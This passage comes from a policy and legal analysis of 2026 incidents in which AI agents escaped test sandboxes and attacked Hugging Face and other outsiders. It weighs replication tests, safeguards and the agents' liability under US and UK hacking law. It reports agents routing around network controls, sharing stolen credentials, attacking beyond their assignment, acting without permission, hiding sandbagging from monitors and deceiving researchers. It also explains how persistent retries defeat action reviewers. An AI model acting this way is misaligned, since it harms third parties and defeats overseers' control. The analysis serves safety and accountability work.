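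Those models are old now, and so are the 13 that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested in the follow-up, which were all available by the end of January 2026. The follow-up defines self-replication as deploying a complete working replica on another machine without human supervision. It added a test in which the model had limited resources and faced repeated threats of termination, which is closer to a real outbreak than a test in which nobody tries to stop the model.

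Liu and colleagues also separate "uplift", in which AI helps a person to attack, from "autonomy", in which AI runs the attack itself. They measure uplift with capture-the-flag exercises and autonomy with whole attacks in 32 simulated environments. In the exercises, models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own mistakes. An agent with that weakness might copy itself successfully on a familiar machine but get stuck on an unfamiliar one.

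UK AISI's test suite, RepliBench, breaks replication into smaller tasks, which cover obtaining resources, acquiring a model's weights, installing them on new computers and keeping the copy running. AISI reported that success on its replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In the original RepliBench study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed most tasks within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups.

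As Air and colleagues point out, RepliBench scores each skill separately and never tests a model on the whole process, so a 60% score does not mean that a model could replicate across the internet 60% of the time. If an agent needed four steps and had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), assuming independent chances and no retries. A good agent would retry, so the real figure could be much higher.

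Air and colleagues' own experiments came closer to testing the whole process, but only against easy targets at known addresses. Nobody has published an official test of whether a leading model can find its own targets, copy itself across defended networks and survive attempts to remove it.

### The argument that cyber thresholds are enough

OpenAI's position makes a good deal of sense. An agent could spread by hacking, so a developer that restricts dangerous hacking ability has already restricted one way for it to spread. A separate replication threshold could require the same safeguards twice.

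Models could also cross a threshold too early. If a developer had set its threshold at half of AISI's tasks, some models would have crossed it in 2025, yet none of the incidents of 2026 is known to have involved an agent copying itself across the internet. A threshold that models cross without becoming noticeably more dangerous wastes time and money and makes people take the next one less seriously.

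The cyber threshold worked for Astra, at least in part. Reaching Critical led OpenAI to tighten its protections against hostile users and unauthorised actions by the model. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of runs. Astra, which is far better at hacking, did not do so in any run. OpenAI cautioned in a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

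This result also suggests that Astra is less inclined to escape than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite being more able to. No capability threshold can measure that inclination. A replication threshold would have the same limitation if it measured only whether a model could copy itself when told to.

### The argument for a separate threshold

The best reason for a separate autonomous-replication threshold is that an agent can spread without beating strong defences. Its reproduction number depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach and how reliably it sets up copies on them. An agent that could never get into a well-protected bank might still spread across neglected servers, and a framework based on attacks against hardened targets could underestimate that risk.

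METR's 2024 "rogue replication" threat model describes autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Such an agent could spread without being especially good at cyberattacks, or perhaps without hacking at all, by earning or stealing money and renting servers under false names. OpenAI's research category covers this possibility but requires no safeguards before a release.

The danger also changes once copies can run on their own, because the developer can no longer switch them off. In tests by Air and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B needed only one GPU and left working copies as often as GPT-5.4 did.

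In 2025, AISI put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the leading models, and a later measurement found a smaller gap. AISI warns that these gaps may not predict how soon open models will match the jumps that hosted models made in 2026. Still, a developer deciding whether to publish weights cannot assume that autonomous replication is a concern only for its largest competitors.

The objection that existing tests are too easy is an argument for better tests. A useful test would let the agent hack, rent or borrow new machines while defenders removed its copies. It would count every copy that kept working, whether it ran its own model or called a hosted one, and record what it would take to shut each one down. The developer would then know how far the agent could spread and whether blocking an account would stop it.

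For a hosted model, a cyber threshold is probably enough to trigger the main safeguards if it covers testing inside the company and both easy and hard targets. Open-weight models need a separate replication threshold, because the developer has to find out before publishing the weights whether copies of the model can survive without its support.

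## Which safeguards would have prevented the harm

Developers can filter requests to a model, train the model to respect limits, confine it to a sandbox and monitor its work. Potential victims can secure their own systems. Investigators can compare these safeguards by asking whether the harm would still have happened if one of them had been added or removed and the rest of the incident had stayed the same.

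A safeguard would have prevented the harm only if the agent and its operator would not have found another way to do the same harm. Persistent agents make this hard to judge. After OpenAI blocked the flaws that its agents had used to take over the package server, the agents found another within days and went on to attack Hugging Face. A hostile operator can also adapt, for example by switching to another model.

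### Classifiers and limits on access

OpenAI and UK AISI had switched off their misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests or outputs, to measure the models' full capabilities. The incidents are therefore not evidence that classifiers fail. OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Leaving them on would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

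But the classifiers would also have blocked the test, because they detect hacking and hacking was the agents' assigned task. The tester in Case B has the same problem, since the job requires a model that will attack the manufacturer. The developer would have to relax its filters for the tester, which would remove much of their protection against an escape.

Classifiers suit Case A better because the developer wants to block the whole job. If a hosted model's classifiers stopped the criminal at the start, they would protect the manufacturer and the other 60 organisations. But they might fail, since the state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in 2025 got it to cooperate by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

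Developers can also limit who gets a model's most dangerous abilities. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, at launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code and fix flaws but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI planned to relax some of these restrictions for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Limits like these would not have prevented the July incidents, because the operators were the developer and a trusted government tester. They could stop the criminal in Case A, who would have to pass as a defender to get access.

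Restrictions can also hinder victims. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs for Hugging Face's staff. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, recommend a US federal strategy to give agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the strongest cyber models. Such access might have sped up the investigation, but it would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face.

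### Kimi K3.1 Pro and downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot rely on filters, because filters run on the developer's own servers and anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. They can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see what they do with the model and has no account to ban. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

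A model's own safeguards may offer little protection. UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Moonshot tried to remove some of the hacking ability from its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the open-weight version, which it published on 4 November 2026, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

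Moonshot then tested this safeguard by comparing the released version with one trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts to write a working exploit for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3, the older model, had solved 33.3%, so the released version was still far better at hacking.

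A drop of that size would rarely stop an outbreak. Suppose each copy of an agent made about 10% fewer new copies, in proportion to that drop. The outbreak would die out only if each copy had previously made fewer than about 1.12 new ones on average. A criminal could also use a different open model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, or train the missing skills back into Kimi.

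Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from extending the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It says that hosted models released three months or more earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. It also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. These are reasonable arguments for releasing the model, but they do not make the data cuts a strong safeguard. All the scores come from Moonshot's internal test, which outsiders cannot check.

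### Instructions and the production set-up

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reran ExploitGym using the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) from its products instead of the short, generic prompt it normally gives research models. This change cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary and ran them on its own test. It changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result does not show how much either change would achieve alone. Its technical report names ChatGPT's harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

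A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the harm. About 700 agents took part in the attack, so a reduction spread evenly across them would have left about seven. Those seven would have had far less help from other agents and might never have got into Hugging Face. But finding the 14 exposed credentials took only one agent, as did uploading the first malicious dataset.

UK AISI has more direct evidence on whether instructions prevent harm. Before Astra's release, it ran the model through difficult cyber challenges in which other language models simulated all the computers and people. Gooding reports that when nobody had said whether Astra could use the internet, it attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the researchers prohibited internet use, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain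 attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate more than twice as high as 12%.

An explicit ban might well have prevented AISI's own incident in July, when the agents had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. Ten of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned action. If a ban had cut the rate thirtyfold, as it did in the simulations, the expected number of such runs would have been about 0.3, with roughly a 70% chance of none. This estimate is rough because most of the July actions came from Mythos 5, not Astra.

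Some agents ignore limits they recognise, as METR found with many of those that attacked Hugging Face. Telling an agent to ask for permission first may not be enough either. In a set of AISI simulations chosen as likely to tempt the model, Astra tried to ask 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

### How far alignment training carries over

Instructions work only if training has made the model inclined to follow them. OpenAI says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in OpenAI's re-creation of the Hugging Face attack. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol.

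One possible explanation is that Astra often suspected AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. That is only partly reassuring, because Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package on the real PyPI after concluding that its environment was staged. A model may also learn to behave well in one kind of test but not in another.

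*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, supports that second explanation with experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

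If OpenAI had trained its agents only on re-creations of the Hugging Face attack, the agents might have avoided that attack and still broken into another company. Broader training might have done more, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test it on a large group of agents with impossible hacking tasks. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

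Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authorised scope and of reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

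Cancelling the release kept the model away from customers who might have given it access to their systems. Cancelling a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model behind most of it was never due for release. To prevent a similar incident, a developer has to act on poor alignment results before running a model internally with tools.

### Monitoring and an earlier alarm

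OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The alert would have come by 10 July, while the agents were still collecting credentials and looking for ways in.

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert about the agents on 27 June and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, teams that receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitor and this rule together would probably have prevented the attack, but the monitor alone might not have.

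OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so it knew what to look for. The agents had also written openly about what they were doing. Monitors do much worse when a model hides its intentions. Gooding reports that when testers told Astra to conceal that it was deliberately underperforming, the monitors reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another.

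OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system on records of the attack. In this system, a second model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A persistent agent could still get past it. If the reviewer had a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, an agent that made 20 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. To prevent this, someone would have to stop the run after repeated blocks.

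### Closing every way out

Containment would have prevented the harm to outsiders in every laboratory incident that reached them. If the agents had had no route to the internet, OpenAI's agents could have attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the set-up error in Claude's case would not have mattered, and AISI's agents could not have contacted the maintainer of a real software project.

Closing every route out of a sandbox is difficult because a useful sandbox usually needs some connections. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out by making the package server send requests for it. OpenAI has since cut these test environments off from that server.

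Isolating the agents from each other would have been a weaker safeguard because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had already reached an outside website about 16 hours before they started using the rebuilt server as a message board. But without the board, they could not have shared the stolen credentials so easily, and far fewer would probably have joined the attack.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The flaws in OpenAI's package server support this view, since the company could not have patched flaws it did not know about. It could have removed the server from the test, but the agents would then have had fewer tools.

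### The victims' own defences

Fixing one flaw at Hugging Face would probably not have stopped the attack. Less than 12 hours after the agents first made one of the company's servers reveal information, they used a different flaw to run commands there. Limiting the credentials available on those servers would have made the attack harder with either technique, because the agents used those credentials to get further into the company's systems.

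Revoking the 14 exposed user credentials beforehand might have delayed the agents. But OpenAI's agents had already found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, so they might well have found more.

The best example of a victim's defence preventing harm is the AISI incident, in which a software project's maintainer refused the Mythos 5 agent's malicious code. Without that refusal, the code could have gone into software that other people use. AISI's monitoring did not raise its alarm until data was already leaving through Tor.

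UK AISI describes another near miss, in which a member of the public was suspicious of the agent's code and opened it only in an isolated environment. The people in these cases protected themselves and others, but they had not agreed to take part in AISI's test. As Gooding observes, the operator benefits from an agent's initiative, while a maintainer may have to detect an attack.

### The best safeguard in Cases A and B

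The table applies the same test to the hypothetical cases. Case A has two columns because the results depend largely on whether the criminal uses a hosted model.

| Safeguard | Case A, hosted model | Case A, open-weight model | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and access limits | Could stop the whole attack | The criminal can remove the filters | The developer has to relax them for the tester |
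| Alignment training and instructions | Could stop the spread if the criminal set a limit | The criminal can weaken the training | Make the spread less likely |
| Containment and monitoring by the operator | The criminal has little reason to use them | Same | Could stop the spread |
| Victims' defences | Could stop the attack or the spread | Same | Could stop the spread |

In Case A, if the model is hosted, the developer's classifiers and access limits would prevent the most harm, because they can stop the criminal before anyone is harmed. If the criminal has downloaded the model, the victims' own defences would prevent the most, because they are the only safeguard in the table that the criminal does not control. Each of the 60 organisations would need to defend itself, although one that stopped the agent early might also protect others.

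Containment would do the most to prevent harm in Case B, but the tester cannot provide it alone. Even if the tester's computer can connect only to the manufacturer's addresses, an agent that takes control of one of the manufacturer's machines can use it to attack a supplier, much as OpenAI's agents used the package server. The manufacturer would also have to block connections from its network to outsiders during the test. If it could not do that without halting production, the tester could set the harness to require a person's approval before the agent entered each new machine.

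To choose a safeguard, it is more useful to know where the model runs and who controls the networks it can reach than whether the incident is labelled an accident, misuse or misalignment. The label "accident" correctly suggests containment in Case B. In Case A, "misuse" suggests classifiers, which is right for a hosted model but wrong for a downloaded one, although the crime is the same. OpenAI described the attack on Hugging Face as misalignment, but cutting the test off from the internet would have protected Hugging Face more reliably than any alignment training yet tested.

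## Criminal and civil liability of operators and developers

If a tester could have prevented an escape by blocking outside addresses, the victims have a good argument that the tester should pay for the damage. Whether the tester also committed a crime depends mostly on what the tester intended.

### Intent in the US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Its current text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which takes in practically every machine on the internet. One offence is to intentionally access such a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Section 1030(a)(5) adds three offences that involve damage:

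| Offence | What the offender does | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command | Intends it | 10 years, or more if someone is seriously hurt or killed |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation | None required, but there must be both damage and loss | 1 year |

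The 10-year and 5-year terms apply only if the crime causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway.

Both (B) and (C) require intentional access. None of the three offences covers someone who only carelessly lets a program break into another person's computer.

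### The Morris ruling

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the best-known ruling on intent, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of the Morris worm's author. According to the court, Morris wanted to expose weak security and designed the worm not to interfere with normal use. Dealing with it cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The law at the time applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorisation and, by damaging information or blocking authorised use, caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. In the 1984 version of the law, Congress had put the word "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. From this change, the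 judges concluded that only the unauthorised access had to be intentional.

Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access, because he had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court replied that he had exploited holes in the mail and user-lookup programs rather than using them as intended, and had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

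The trial judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision.

Congress has since rewritten the offence, and (a)(5)(A) now requires intentional damage. The ruling is therefore a better guide to (B) and (C), where "intentionally" describes only the access, as it did in the earlier version.

### Applying the law to Cases A and B

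The criminal in Case A meant to break into the manufacturer's computers. Locking its files would be intentional damage under (A), and demanding money to unlock them would be a separate extortion offence.

Intent is harder to prove for the other 60 organisations. If the criminal let the agent spread wherever it could, the case is close to that of Morris, who meant his worm to enter other people's computers even though he did not pick each target. If the criminal told the agent to stay inside the manufacturer's network, a prosecutor would struggle to prove intent to access anyone else's.

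Even then, (B) and (C) might apply. Both require intentional access to "a protected computer" and damage "as a result of such conduct", but their wording does not expressly require the damage to be to the same computer. A prosecutor could argue that the criminal intentionally broke into the manufacturer and that this caused the damage at the other 60. The prosecutor would also have to show under (B) that the criminal knew about the risk and ignored it, while the criminal's attitude to the damage would not matter under (C).

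That argument does not apply to Case B, because the manufacturer authorised the tester's initial access and the tester did not mean to enter anyone else's systems. The Morris court quoted a Senate report, according to which Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Alston & Bird, discusses a security agent that leaves the environment it has permission to test and enters a third party's systems. The firm thinks criminal intent would be much harder to prove in that case than if a user had ordered the hack. Intent could be easier to prove if the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent too many permissions.

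The firm also points to wilful blindness, a doctrine under which a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact can be treated as knowing it. The doctrine might apply to a tester who refused to look at the agent's logs. But it substitutes only for knowledge, and (B) and (C) require intentional access, so it might not be enough to convict the tester.

If the tester noticed the spread and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the later break-ins were intentional.

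In Case C, the operator's nationality matters because the CFAA exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity by US agencies but not by foreign agencies.

### Whether OpenAI committed a crime

OpenAI's position resembles the tester's, because it intended its agents to attack practice targets on its own machines. Lawyers and other commentators disagree about whether the company committed a crime against Hugging Face.

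*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a case under (B) is plausible. OpenAI told highly capable models to exploit vulnerabilities, deliberately disabled safeguards and left a restricted connection to the outside. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk. The alert cites Morris and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court found that a claimant had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car.

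Under (B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally accessed Hugging Face's systems. Neither precedent helps prove that intent, because Porsche meant to update the car and Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, makes this objection most bluntly: "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." Voss is a software developer, not a lawyer, but the statute's wording supports the point.

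*OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, from the legal news site Above the Law, argues that the models intended to get into Hugging Face and that the CFAA does not require malice. Yet it concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible. Companies routinely remove a model's guardrails to measure its hacking ability, much as a carmaker might remove the brakes for a crash test.

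Voss objects that finding the intent in a model means treating it as a legal person. Comparing the agents to a dog doesn't help either, because an owner who orders a dog to attack someone is guilty for having wanted the attack, and nobody at OpenAI wanted this one. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay propose instead to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it without making the system a person. Voss likes the idea but says the laws needed for it do not exist.

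The intent-gap view is more convincing on the facts known so far. OpenAI's staff had seen agents go where they were not allowed, which is evidence that the staff knew about a risk, but not that they meant the agents to break into another company. This assessment could change if internal records showed that someone knew about the attack on Hugging Face and let it continue.

There is little precedent for or against liability. Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Voss points out that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after its fatal self-driving car crash in 2018, although the company had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, but nobody had an equivalent role in OpenAI's test.

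President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues think this increases the risk for companies that test agents with reduced guardrails. But the order creates no new offence, so prosecutors must still prove intentional access. The order is more relevant to the criminal in Case A.

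### The gap in UK law

British prosecutors would face a similar obstacle. The offence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that this does not appear to describe what OpenAI did. The firm identifies a possible gap in the law and asks whether, and when, it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The article does not discuss the Act's other offences.

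An offence of reckless release could cover a tester who launched a powerful agent with no network limits. It could also deter useful security tests if testers had to guess which precautions a jury would accept. Parliament could reduce that problem by listing minimum precautions, such as blocking outside addresses, though the list would need regular updates.

Mishcon de Reya also warns that people who fight back may break the law. Suppose the tester in Case B logs in to the 60 organisations' machines and deletes the copies. Unlike the original spread, these logins are deliberate, and the organisations have not agreed to them. The tester might have to hope that prosecutors would decide not to bring charges. Asking each organisation for permission first would be legally safer but slower.

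### Negligence after July 2026

Victims can win a negligence suit without proving intent, but they have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused them harm of a kind the defendant could have foreseen.

The Hugging Face attack will make it harder for an operator to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Mishcon de Reya points out that the next organisation in OpenAI's position can hardly say it had never heard of one.

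OpenAI had some evidence beforehand, because its researchers co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, published on 11 May 2026. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 by exploiting vulnerabilities other than the assigned ones. When the researchers turned on OpenAI's production filters, the filters stopped the model before its first tool call in 88.2% of runs, and in the rest it never got past looking around. Voss expects anyone who sues for negligence to point to these results, because OpenAI ran the July tests with the filters off.

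The results do not settle the matter. An agent that exploits an unintended flaw in a practice machine is still inside the test, and OpenAI had to turn the filters off to measure what the model could do. The claim would be stronger if it focused on containment and monitoring, which OpenAI could have improved without spoiling the test.

In Frazier, Salib and Patja (2026), *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*, a podcast transcript, the law professor Peter Salib offers another reason to think the escape was foreseeable. In May, someone at OpenAI found an agent using the message board and shut the board down without raising the alarm. Salib thinks this makes sense only if models try to get around their limits all the time. If so, OpenAI's staff had become used to the behaviour that later caused the harm. Salib is speculating about what the person knew, but a court could order OpenAI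 to produce the records.

Companies can prepare a defence in advance. Cohen and colleagues recommend that, before any test with reduced safeguards, they record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them. The tester in Case B could use such a record to show reasonable care. The record could also help the 60 organisations if it showed that the tester had considered blocking outside addresses and decided against it.

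Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to show that someone violated it, which again raises the problem of intent. They have two years to sue, and they cannot bring claims under the statute for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Prosecutors can add up losses from a related series of attacks on different computers to reach the $5,000 minimum, but private claimants cannot, so an organisation that spent $3,000 on cleaning up might have to rely on state law.

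### Liability without fault

A company is normally liable for what its employees do on the job, even if its managers did nothing wrong. According to Voss, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this rule cannot apply to AI models because they are neither people nor employees. Weil illustrates the rule with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the first bouncer, since they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. If they had been human employees, OpenAI would probably have been liable.

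Weil would hold developers strictly liable for harm their models cause, by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who blast with explosives or keep wild animals already pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because care cannot make the activity safe. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance from the time they first deploy a model internally. That requirement would have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

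This would spare victims a long argument about what counted as reasonable care in a new field. It would also give developers a reason to pay for precautions that a court might not think to require.

The comparison with explosives is weaker for the incidents of 2026, because ordinary care, such as cutting the tests off from the internet, could have prevented much of the harm. A defender of strict liability could reply that OpenAI tried to contain its agents and still failed because of a flaw it did not know about. Strict liability fits frontier development better if such failures continue after developers have fixed the obvious mistakes. Voss describes Weil's proposal as an argument about what the law should be rather than a statement of current law.

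Product liability is closer to current practice. It can make a manufacturer pay for a defective design, or for failing to warn about a danger, without proof of carelessness. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, already makes both claims against OpenAI.

In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a report on another chatbot case, the law professor Robin Feldman says a court will weigh the alleged defect against the effect of fixing it. With a hacking agent, that could be difficult, because a model that refused every attack would not have spread to the 60 organisations in Case B but would have been useless to the tester. The claimants would have a much better alternative to put to a court if they could show that the developer could have built a model that attacked only the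 listed systems.

Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack poorly because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never sold. It fits Case B better if the tester bought access to the model.

### California's limit on the autonomy defence

The California law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which quotes the law.

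Under AB 316, a claimant still has to prove the underlying claim, and a defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care. The law applies only to civil cases, so it would not help prosecutors prove intent.

The first test could come from a lawsuit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law, which covers a person who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it. LASST relies on AB 316 to answer the argument that the agents, not OpenAI, did the hacking.

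Because this law covers causing access, it fits AI agents better than the CFAA offences do, but the claimant still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST therefore also alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The warnings in May and June support part of that allegation, but they do not show that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face.

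LASST wants the court to prohibit OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is not asking for damages. It argues that a repeat is likely and lists other attacks that came to light after July, including one on the software package registry RubyGems and others on Australian government websites. LASST also has to show that it has the right to sue, and says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

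Hugging Face, the most obvious claimant, is not involved. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said soon after the attack that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Weil points out that a lawsuit would otherwise face few practical obstacles, because OpenAI had identified itself, publicly described how it had weakened its safeguards, and could easily afford to pay.

### State investigations and California's lawsuit

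State attorneys general acted before LASST did. On 3 August, Alabama and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records and to stop testing advanced exploitation until it could show it could control the tests, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI's Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026).

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the attack as an "AI lab leak" and says that the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws. The announcement is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Alabama may have trouble connecting a break-in at another AI company with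 harm to consumers, unless the documents show that OpenAI misled its customers about safety.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. In the Attorney General's complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance (roughly, endangering the public at large) and seeks court orders against OpenAI and civil penalties. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first such lawsuit by a US state over the attack.

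The state rejects the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by saying that such tests were strictly controlled. These claims do not require proof that OpenAI meant to hack anyone, so they are more promising than a prosecution under the CFAA.

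The state says OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report says its own staff made the connection when they found the stolen credentials. Either way, the attack had been over for about a week by then, which helps the state's argument about poor monitoring.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Guardian's report, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, does not describe the 80 incidents, so the number is weak evidence of how often agents have harmed outsiders. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Even if that is true, other companies' failures would not show that OpenAI had taken reasonable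 care, and they could make the risk look more foreseeable.

### When the operator did not build the model

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the claimants did not have to divide the blame between a developer and an operator. In Cases A and B, these are different parties.

The criminal in Case A would owe damages to all 61 victims but might be impossible to find or unable to pay. The 60 other organisations would then seek damages from the developer. If the criminal had let the agent spread freely, the developer could argue that the criminal's deliberate act caused the harm. AB 316 would not prevent that argument, because it blames a person rather than the AI.

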